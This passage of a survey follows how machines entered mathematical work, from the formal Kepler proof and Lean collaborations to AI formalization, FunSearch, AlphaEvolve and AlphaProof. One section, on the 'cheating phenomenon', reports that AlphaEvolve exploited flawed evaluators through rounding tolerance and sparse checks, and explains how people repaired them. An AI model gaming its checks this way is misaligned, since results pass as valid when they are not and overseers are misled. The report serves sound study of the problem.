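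No single run of a proof assistant has produced this theorem from start to finish. The main HOL Light run proved an implication:

```
the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
  ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

If the inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete, the Kepler conjecture follows. Many separate HOL Light runs proved the inequalities in parallel. To combine the results, the team modified HOL Light to accept a theorem from another run if a digital fingerprint matched. The fingerprint covered the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it. Combining the results this way also confirmed that none were missing.

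Isabelle proved that the list of graphs was complete. A person translated that statement by hand into HOL Light, which took it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. The risk is fairly small, because the translation needed no new mathematics and both systems read the graphs from the same file, but no kernel checked that the two statements have the same meaning. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, Harrison and Solovyev took steps toward redoing the graph proof in HOL Light. Solovyev's experiments suggest that redoing it would take about 3,000 hours.

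Adams also audited the result. He held that an auditor must assume bad intent rather than argue that an innocent mistake is unlikely. He replayed the main part of the proof in a third system, HOL Zero. Josef Urban, who was also on the team, and an anonymous referee each reran all the computations.

### Why Hales rewrote the proof first

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who try to improve it. He counts himself a revisionist. Every week he asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing what he had would help more, and until shortly before the end the answer was always to revise.

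Hales rebuilt his 1998 proof partly to shorten the written argument. The regions into which he had divided space took many words to describe as precisely as a formal proof requires. The revised text reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way to divide space, and Hales based the new proof on it. This required more cases and longer calculations but made the written argument much shorter.

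Each new concept added work because it needed its own library of lemmas, so Hales organized the proof around a small number of concepts and borrowed the hypermaps that Gonthier had used for the four color theorem. He broke long arguments into short lemmas and made the chapters as independent as possible so that many people could work at once. He published the resulting blueprint, a detailed plan for formalization, in 2012 as the book *Dense Sphere Packings*.

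The rewriting also shifted work from people to computers. In 1998 Hales and Ferguson had done as much as they could by hand and used the computer as a last resort, but in the blueprint, calculations replaced many laborious lemmas. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, reported that simplifications had reduced the time for the calculations from about 2,000 hours to about 20 and cut the amount of special code by a factor of more than ten.

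Hales regretted not rewriting the program that gave the Isabelle proof its definition of a planar graph. He had designed that code around 1993 without any thought of verifying it. He later had to prove, in HOL Light, that a translation of a translation of a translation of the program was correct, which he describes as "a very unpleasant experience".

### What formalization found

The most serious error was in the written argument. The 1998 proof simplified the regions between points on the central sphere by sliding groups of points around until each region was a single polygon. It overlooked the possibility that another ball might block a moving point. Hales, Harrison and colleagues needed about 13 pages to show that this never happens. People found the gap while rewriting the argument for the blueprint, not by checking it with a kernel.

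They also listed dozens of smaller corrections of errors such as 0.2274 in place of 0.02274, a missing definition and a misplaced section. One lemma needed new calculations. By the end the team had corrected hundreds of small errors.

Hales's graph program was more reliable than his text. In *Flyspeck I*, Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz (2006) rewrote the program in Isabelle, proved that the new version could not miss a tame graph, and compared the results. Hales's list had 5,128 graphs and theirs had 2,771. His was missing none, but it contained many duplicates. It also contained some graphs that weren't tame, because his program had skipped part of one test to save time. Bauer also noticed that the program checked a condition missing from the written definition of "tame", and Hales added it before publication. The list later grew to 18,762 graphs only because the definition changed in the blueprint.

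The old program had one real bug, in a shortcut based on symmetry. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty part, but the bug caused an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs. The referees were therefore right to be confident in the result, though their doubts about the code didn't lead them to the gap in the text. The formal proof does not certify the 1998 proof, because the team formalized a different argument.

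### Who did the seven tasks

| Task | In the Kepler proof | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Kepler's question of 1611, which Hales took up | People |
| Stating it | The density bound, and later a formal statement without volumes | People |
| Choosing the route | Fejes Tóth's finite problem; Hales's and then Marchal's division of space | People |
| Inventing the key ideas | The definition of "tame" and the choice of inequalities | People, with help from numerical experiments |
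| Searching and carrying out the steps | Listing graphs, proving inequalities and solving linear programs; writing the rest of the argument | Machines for the calculations, people for the rest |
| Checking | The 1998 proof; the formal proof; the statement and its translation | Referees, who did not finish; proof assistants; people |
| Explaining | About 300 pages on why the calculations are enough | People |

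People made all the strategic decisions, but they made them to suit the machines. Hales took up the problem when computers could prove his inequalities, and he changed the argument again when proof assistants had to check it. He has since suggested letting machines help choose the route of the proof. Many different collections of inequalities would prove the theorem, some much faster to check than others, and he thinks machine learning might find a faster one than he and his colleagues did.

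## Group projects in Lean and automatic formalization

The Flyspeck team could work from three continents because a kernel checked their contributions. Over the following decade, mathematicians using Lean regularly organized research this way, first for existing proofs and then for millions of small unanswered questions. By the second half of 2026, AI systems could do most of the formalizing.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

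In 2019 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem that Scholze thought might be his most important so far. He doubted that anyone else had gone through the details, and he wasn't quite sure of the proof himself. On December 5, 2020, he publicly challenged users of proof assistants to formalize it.

The theorem is part of condensed mathematics, Clausen and Scholze's reworking of topology, which makes it easier to do algebra with spaces such as the real line. By the theorem, certain groups are zero, so some obstructions to doing algebra with real vector spaces never arise. The proof is difficult partly because balls in these spaces can have dents, while many standard arguments only work for convex shapes, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. In one example, the unit ball in the plane consists of the points where √|x| + √|y|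 is at most 1. This ball contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not the point (½, ½) halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41.

Johan Commelin, who led the formalization, had asked Scholze for the public statement. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he feared spending two years on the proof only to hear that everyone already believed it because Scholze had proved it. The Topos Institute (2022) counted about 15 contributors. Within half a year they had verified the part that worried Scholze most. They finished on July 14, 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

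Scholze wrote in June 2021 that the proof was correct apart from small imprecisions. He said he had learned from the project that an abstract construction in the proof could be replaced with an explicit one, which Commelin had found. He had also come to understand why his own argument worked. The team had to formalize some convex geometry for one lemma, and this made him see that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

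### The polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem

In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture. One version is about a set A of strings of n zeros and ones, which are added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. A set is closed under addition if the sum of any two members is also a member. The theorem describes sets that are nearly closed. If the number of distinct sums of two members of A is at most K times the number of members, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some closed set, no larger than A, are enough to cover A.

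Tao decided to formalize the proof at once. On November 13 he wrote in the chat forum of the Lean community (2023) that the project was just getting started. About two dozen people finished it in three weeks.

They worked from a blueprint made with a tool that Patrick Massot and others had written for Lean. The tool draws each definition and lemma as a point in a graph, with lines to the results it depends on, and colors the points to show which ones still need a statement or a proof. If lemma C follows from lemmas A and B, three people can each prove one at the same time. The person working on C uses A and B as stated, with `sorry` in place of their proofs until the others are done.

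Tao remarked that this let people prove a lemma without knowing the overall argument, and let mathematicians who knew the argument work on the blueprint without knowing Lean. Two weeks into the project, Tao (2023) wrote that the blueprint was as important as the Lean code. He could write most of this one in advance because the proof was short, but he expected larger projects to need a group to write theirs.

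Tao also had to keep track of the volunteers. He posted lists of open tasks and recorded by hand who had claimed each one.

### Twenty-two million questions

Tao's next project, the Equational Theories Project, began in September 2024 without a finished proof to work from. It had more than fifty contributors and reached its main goal on April 14, 2025. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

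A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members into a member of the set. A law is an equation that holds for all members, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project's participants asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

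Some of the answers are easy to find by hand. For example, law 41, x ◇ x = y ◇ z, implies law 46, x ◇ y = z ◇ w. Law 41 holds for all values of its variables, so any members a, b, c and d of a magma that obeys it satisfy both a ◇ a = a ◇ b and a ◇ a = c ◇ d. Therefore a ◇ b = c ◇ d, which is law 46.

A counterexample can settle a question the other way. Law 854 is x = x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ (x ◇ z)), and law 4 is x = x ◇ y. This magma has two members, 0 and 1:

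| x ◇ y | y = 0 | y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The operation ◇ obeys law 854. If x is 0, the right side is 0 because 0 ◇ anything is 0. If x is 1, the right side is 1 if (y ◇ z) ◇ (1 ◇ z) is 0, which it always is. When z is 0, 1 ◇ z is 1, and anything ◇ 1 is 0. When z is 1, y ◇ z is 0, and 0 ◇ anything is 0. But 1 ◇ 1 is 0, which breaks law 4, so law 854 does not imply law 4.

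Programs checked all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four members, which took 165 processor-hours. A selection of 524 tables refuted most of the false implications. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five members, too many to try. Some false implications have no finite counterexample, so people had to build infinite ones.

Most of the true implications come from laws that hold only in magmas with one member. For example, the law x = y ◇ z forces all members to be equal, because any two values of x both equal y ◇ z. Every law holds in a magma with one member, so each of these laws implies all the others. There are 1,496 of them, and they account for about 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

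Only 10,657 true implications needed their own proof. The rest followed by chaining implications or by reversing the operands of every ◇. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed logical rules, could find all the necessary proofs.

| Who or what | Implications settled | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs trying every small table | 13,632,566 false ones | 62% |
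| Automated provers and simple rewriting programs, with a few proofs by hand | About 8.2 million true ones | 37% |
| Other methods, many of them devised by people and run by programs | About 223,000 false ones | 1% |

Perhaps two dozen of the last group each needed its own construction. The hardest case was proving that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

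Language models contributed little to the mathematics. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one particular law implies, which accounted for at most 4,693 of the project's 22 million questions. It was otherwise useful mainly for code completion and for building the project's web pages. Bolan and colleagues write that on the difficult implications the models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. This account covers only the public models of 2024 and early 2025.

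### Checking the work of strangers

In the earlier Polymath projects, mathematicians worked on problems together on blogs, and moderators had to read and combine the contributions. Moderators could not have done that for the 22 million questions in Tao's project. Instead, volunteers claimed tasks online and submitted Lean code, and scripts compiled it and ran additional checkers before a person reviewed it. The scripts also prevented two people from claiming the same task, so the organizers didn't have to do the bookkeeping Tao had done in 2023.

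Programs translated the automated provers' output into Lean proofs for the kernel to check, so participants did not have to trust the provers. This check could not catch a problem that had been stated incorrectly. More than once, participants left out a "for all" when typing a problem into a prover and got false proofs of an implication that the project never settled. The organizers therefore reviewed the definitions and theorem statements themselves. Lean checked only a core set of implications, and ordinary programs derived the rest of the 22 million from it.

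### How an AI system formalizes a known proof

Autoformalization is formalization by an AI system. Systems that search for proofs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, also train on its output, but the goal of the projects described here was the formal proof itself.

For a short result, Axiom gives its system AxiomProver a list of definitions and a theorem stated in ordinary mathematical language. AxiomProver translates the statement into Lean and looks for a proof that Lean accepts. When Lean rejects an attempt, the error message shows where it failed, and a system of this kind can revise the code and try again.

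A long proof needs many intermediate theorems, and many agents have to coordinate their work on them. For its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic did this with Prove2Me, a platform built by Henry Yuen, Kunal Marwaha and two members of Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform records which theorems depend on which, so people and agents can work on different branches in parallel. Claude's agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and 29,500 by the end.

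A false intermediate statement can't get into the finished proof, but agents can waste a lot of time trying to prove one. Excerpts from Claude's reasoning that Anthropic published show one way to avoid this. Before relying on a statement about the points with rational coordinates on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, Claude substituted the point (5, 9) and found that both sides equal 90. It then compared the statement with a published classification.

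### Overtaking a human project

In June 2025 Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and colleagues opened a website for formalizing Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. They had divided the proof into small tasks for volunteers. Math, Inc., a startup, showed them some pieces that its system Gauss had formalized, then stopped writing to them. Gauss later formalized the whole proof during a test by the company, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

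Hariharan's team had planned to base an undergraduate's thesis on part of the work. Hariharan said it had been their project and they had worked hard on it for two years. For the related proof in 24 dimensions, Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the paper, which Gauss turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean.

### What the gap of 246 required of people

Axiom's formalization of a theorem about prime numbers left much more of the planning to people. The theorem, as Morrison states it in *Bounded gaps between primes*, is that for every n there are primes p < q with p at least n and q − p at most 246. Yitang Zhang proved the first result of this kind in 2013, with a bound of 70 million. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600, and a Polymath project reduced it to 246. MathWorld lists several papers from August and September 2026 with smaller bounds, down to 186 in a proof attributed to OpenAI's GPT-6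 Astra.

The proof of 246 starts from 50 whole numbers that span a distance of 246. For each prime p, these numbers must miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. For example, 0, 2 and 4 fail because they leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Adding n to each of the 50 numbers gives 50 new numbers, some of which may be prime. If a weighted average of the number of primes among them, taken over many n, is more than 1, then some n gives at least two primes, which are at most 246 apart. The hard part is choosing weights that favor promising values of n. For Maynard's kind of weights, it is enough to show that a certain ratio of integrals can exceed 4, and an exact calculation gives more than 4.0043.

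In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe a project in which people wrote a blueprint, AxiomProver turned it into Lean proofs, and people then reviewed the code and organized it into a library with the help of Axiom's software. The project credits 42 people, eight of them as mathematical contributors.

Seven mathematicians, including Hariharan, wrote the blueprint, which is about 150 pages long. Chen, Hariharan and colleagues followed rules that would make an ordinary article tedious to read. Each definition introduces one object, and each lemma has one conclusion and as few assumptions as possible. Every entry lists what it uses and may refer only to earlier entries, and the authors deleted anything that no later entry used. The blueprint even has a separate entry and proof for the standard fact that the Möbius function, which takes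 the values −1, 0 and 1, adds up to 0 over the divisors of any number above 1.

The blueprint also assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, a proved result about how evenly primes are spread among remainders, and this assumption is missing from Morrison's short statement. Lean therefore checked only that the gap of 246 follows from that theorem.

### Cost and speed

A May 2026 paper from Meta reported formalizing 26 mathematics textbooks, but it was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By November, independent experts were satisfied with far larger projects.

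| Project | Who wrote the Lean proofs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020–2022 | About 15 people | 19 months |
| Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa, 2023 | About two dozen people | 3 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Claude | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | Claude | 30 hours |

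The proofs in the table vary too much in length to measure a rate of progress from them, but the two Fermat entries are for the same theorem, and the second took about a ninth as long as the first. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and it filled about 15,000 pages.

Automatic formalization saves human labor, but somebody has to store, compile and maintain the code it produces, which offsets some of the saving. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the length of the classification as 43.1 million lines, about 17 times the size of Mathlib.

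### Which tasks moved to machines

Machines now write nearly all of the formal steps in the largest projects and have taken over part of the planning. People wrote the blueprint for the gap of 246, but Gauss needed only a paper for the 24-dimensional packing, and Claude wrote its own intermediate statements for Fermat's Last Theorem. People still chose the theorems and remained responsible for what the main statements meant. The AI projects in the table give little evidence of whether machines can find a proof of a new theorem, because each started from an existing human proof.

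Machines can find new things while formalizing. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record of the classification and a new result in group theory, and says it will publish the errata after consulting experts in the field. But Scholze came to understand his own proof while people were working through it with him, and it is less clear who will gain that kind of understanding when machines do the formalizing.

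Bolan and colleagues had a similar worry that, by using automated provers early, the project may have settled some implications before anyone looked for a more interesting proof. For law 854, by contrast, people first developed an elaborate theory to show what the law does not imply, and small counterexamples later made the theory unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues write that nobody would have found the theory if a program had found the counterexamples first.

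## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In the Equational Theories Project, programs looked for counterexamples by trying every small table, a method that was already impractical for tables with five members. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, can handle much larger problems because it searches for a short program that builds the desired object, using candidate programs written by a language model. A more general successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025.

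### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop that starts with two pieces of code written by a person. One is an evaluator, which scores what a candidate program produces. The other is a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function. A trivial version of that function, such as one that always returns 0, is enough to start. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

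1. It picks two earlier programs, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts their versions of the function into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first.
2. The language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid.
4. A database stores the program and its score for use in later prompts.

A search like this can get stuck improving one mediocre idea, so FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deletes the five populations whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a good program in one of the remaining five.

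The language model was Codey, Google's publicly available coding model, and the researchers did not train it further on their problems. They saw it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and they needed about a million samples to get their results. When they replaced it with random edits to the code, the results were clearly worse, though better than they had expected. The skeleton and the selection process therefore also contributed to the results.

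### Cap sets

The best-known result concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. To add two strings, we add the digits in each position and keep only the remainder on division by 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a set of strings in which no three different ones add up to all zeros. Three different strings that add up to all zeros form a line in the grid of all such strings, if lines may leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

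For n = 2 there are nine strings, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set because any three of them add up to 22, 21, 12 or 11, never 00.

A cap set cannot contain five of the nine strings. The strings form three rows according to their first digit. Each row is a line, so it can contain at most two members of a cap set, and five members would have to split as two, two and one. Besides the row, three lines pass through the member that is alone in its row, and they cover all six strings in the other rows. Each of these lines can contain only one more member, so the set has at most four.

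Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings and far too many sets to try. FunSearch's skeleton uses a function written by the model to give each string a priority. It then goes through the strings from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The result is always a cap set, whatever the function, so the evaluator only has to count its members.

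If every priority is 0, the skeleton goes through the strings in numerical order and keeps all those made only of 0s and 1s. That gives four strings for n = 2, the best possible, but only 256 for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. FunSearch found a function that gives 512, though only four of 140 runs did so. For n from 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes.

### What the evolved function does

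The function that gives 512 favors strings without zeros, especially if certain digits match. It compares the second digit with the eighth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the sixth. Following the code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed gives these priorities:

| String | Matching pairs | Priority | What the skeleton does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11111111 | 3 | 564.75 | Adds it |
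| 11112112 | 2 | 255 | Adds it |
| 11110000 | 0 | 192 | Adds it |
| 11111221 | 1 | 174 | Rejects it |

In every position, the digits of the last three strings add up to 3, so the strings form a line and the skeleton rejects the last one.

The 256 strings made of 1s and 2s are also a cap set, but no string can be added to it, because every other string lies on a line with two of them. The evolved function leads the skeleton to take only the 128 of these that have at least two matching pairs. This leaves room for 256 strings with four zeros and 128 with three zeros.

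People worked out this description. They noticed that the first 128 strings in the program's output had no zeros, and checked the code to see which zero-free strings it selected. They then wrote out the whole set as four groups of 128 and found that the construction resembled the known cap set of size 112 for n = 6.

### Using the program to improve the search

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with n. If it has c members, its growth per digit is the nth root of c, and the capacity is the limit of this root as n increases. Writing each string of one cap set in front of each string of another gives a larger cap set, so any example provides a lower bound on the capacity. The set of 512 gives a bound of 2.181, which was below the existing bound of 2.2180. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

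FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 strings of length 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184. To understand the program behind it, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a score that rewarded a clearer priority function. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports in its supplement that the new code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group did not change a string's priority. The admissible set had the same symmetry, which fewer than 1 percent of such sets have.

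They then wrote a new skeleton that considered only symmetric sets. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could search longer strings. It reached a lower bound of 2.2194 at length 15, and at length 24 it found a set of 237,984 strings that raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the bound remained far below the upper bound of 2.756. All 15 runs reported across the three lengths beat the old bound. The researchers estimated that an experiment with two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400.

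In this case, people changed their approach after reading the program the machine had written. A bare list of 792 strings would have made that harder. But not every evolved program is so easy to read. The one behind the 2.2202 bound contains terms with no obvious meaning, such as 0.02 raised to the power of a digit.

### From one function to whole programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system built on the same loop but with fewer restrictions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two:

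| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger language models | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

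AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large changes tend to do well at first, and those that make small corrections tend to do well later.

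The most prominent early result was about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices needs eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that uses complex numbers. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave one that doesn't need them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and improved on it for 14.

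### The test on 67 problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. They also reported the cases where it did worse.

In one of the successes, the space is a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime and lines wrap around as they do for cap sets. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had to write a single program that worked for many primes, so that it would find a general rule. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, it found a set with at most

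p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The improvement is small, because the first two terms were already known.

A high score on many primes doesn't prove a formula for all of them. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, wrote a proof, and another Google system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, however, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the authors checked it by hand.

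They also tested how much a hint helps. A Nikodym set is a relative of a Kakeya set in which every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. For certain two-dimensional grids of q² points, mathematicians already knew how to build Nikodym sets that leave out about q^1.5 points. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. When told what size was possible, but not how to reach it, AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually matched the known result.

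Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. In another Nikodym experiment, in three dimensions, people simplified AlphaEvolve's construction and found a better one, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

### When the search exploits the evaluator

AlphaEvolve keeps any program that scores well, even if it does so only because of a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". A formal statement that is too easy to prove creates a similar problem.

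Tao gave an example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers usually round decimals, so the evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny error. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the differences between the distances smaller than the allowed error.

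An evaluator can also accept an invalid solution if it checks a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function x(x − 0.1) passes, because it is zero at 0 and 0.1 and positive at the other test points. But at 0.05 it is −0.0025. Testing more points makes the gaps between them smaller, but a function can still be negative inside a gap.

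People repaired such evaluators by using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, as in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Where some uncertainty remained, they scored each candidate by its worst case. The cap set evaluator needed none of these fixes because it only counted strings and the skeleton could not produce an invalid set.

An evaluator can be correct and still guide the search badly. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The number of touching pairs is an accurate score, but it doesn't change when two cylinders move from far apart to nearly touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders produced better results faster. Other problems needed an evaluator designed to keep the search from settling on trivial solutions.

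*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, suggests that specifying a problem can take much longer than the few hours of initial setup. The experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. They often couldn't say exactly what they wanted until they saw what the system did with an earlier version.

### Results in 2026

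The work of multiplying two large n × n matrices grows roughly like n^ω for some number ω. Strassen's method showed that ω is at most about 2.81, and mathematicians have been lowering that upper bound ever since. The best method before 2026 turned the search for better bounds into a numerical optimization problem in which any valid solution proves a bound.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reformulated the optimization problem so that they could solve a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000. The program they wrote to solve it accounted for about 60 percent of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's refinements to that program accounted for the rest. The team then certified the bound rigorously.

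That record lasted less than two months. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof by an unreleased OpenAI model that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement nearly 750 times as large as the previous record's.

Other groups have applied the method outside mathematics or rebuilt it. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), engineers used it to optimize code that computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's software. Evaluators are also useful without an evolutionary search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a set of hard mathematical problems for testing AI systems, with programs that check their answers.

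### Which problems fit

Romera-Paredes and colleagues listed three requirements for FunSearch: a fast evaluator, a score that shows how much better one attempt is than another, and a program skeleton with one part to improve. Finding proofs was outside FunSearch's scope because of the second requirement. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and it is unclear how to score a failed attempt by how close it came. AlphaEvolve relaxed the first and third requirements, but it still sometimes performs poorly when the score doesn't improve gradually.

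The method also finds only examples, so it can show that a cap set of 512 strings exists but not that one of 513 is impossible. AlphaEvolve could find a way to multiply matrices with 48 multiplications, but proving a lower bound on that number takes a different kind of argument. General language models have begun to help with such proofs. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) is about the minimum number of multiplications for some families of rectangular matrices.

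Even among problems about examples, Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at those that people could have solved by combining standard ideas, given enough time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

| Task | With FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Open problems with something to construct | People |
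| Stating it | Writing the evaluator, and repairing it when the search exploited it | People |
| Choosing the route | The skeleton and hints; in AlphaEvolve, also the search methods | People, with a growing share by machine |
| Inventing the key ideas | New constructions; the symmetry behind the 2.2202 bound | Machine for the constructions; people recognized the symmetry in its code |
| Searching and carrying out the steps | Writing, running and selecting programs | Machine |
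| Checking | Scoring candidates; checking the evaluator and any general proof | Machine for the scores; people and machines for the rest |
| Explaining | The description of the 512 strings; the proofs about Kakeya sets | People for the first, mostly Deep Think for the second |

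## AlphaProof and formal proof search

AlphaEvolve works best with a score that improves gradually, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, learns from that kind of result. In July 2024 it helped DeepMind reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. General language models have since overtaken it, and in 2026 DeepMind combined one of them with AlphaProof to work on open problems.

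### One step of a proof

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. Lean displays the state of the proof like this:

```
n : ℕ
⊢ 2 ∣ n * (n + 1)
```

The first line gives the only available fact, that n is a natural number. The second gives the goal, that 2 divides n(n + 1). The next step has to be a tactic, and there are endless possibilities. Here are four:

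| Tactic | What Lean does |
| --- | --- |
| `omega` | Reports an error, because this tactic can't reason about a product of two unknowns |
| `exfalso` | Replaces the goal with `False`, which can't be proved from this one fact |
| `induction n` | Leaves two goals: the claim for 0, and the claim for n + 1 assuming it for n |
| `rcases Nat.even_or_odd n` | Leaves two goals: the claim for even n and the claim for odd n |

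Either of the last two tactics can lead to a proof. After `induction n`, the case of 0 is trivial. The case of n + 1 follows from (n + 1)(n + 2) = n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1), because both terms on the right are even. Lean accepts the second tactic without warning that it is hopeless.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) treats choosing tactics much like choosing moves in a game. Its system, AlphaProof, is modeled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network with three billion parameters reads the state, suggests six tactics at a time and estimates how promising each state is. Lean runs the tactics, and every one that works leads to a new state. The search mostly follows the branches with the best estimates, but it also tries some that it has explored less.

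Starting a proof with `induction n` creates two goals, the base case and the inductive step, and both must be proved, whereas a chess player needs only one good move. AlphaProof rates a step that creates several goals by the hardest one, according to notes on the design in *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025).

### Learning from Lean's answers

People have written too few Lean proofs to train a strong system on them alone. After general training, the network learned from 300,000 examples of states and tactics in Mathlib. DeepMind then used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem.

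AlphaProof practiced on these statements and tried to disprove them in half of its attempts. An incorrect translation of a problem could still be useful, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving the statement as written. The network was rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepted, and training on them made it more likely to suggest similar steps.

AlphaProof's training concentrated on difficult statements, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The search limit for a statement started at 250 simulations and grew by 17 percent after each failed attempt, up to 16,000. Statements that AlphaProof had fully mastered got a thousandth of the weight of interesting ones.

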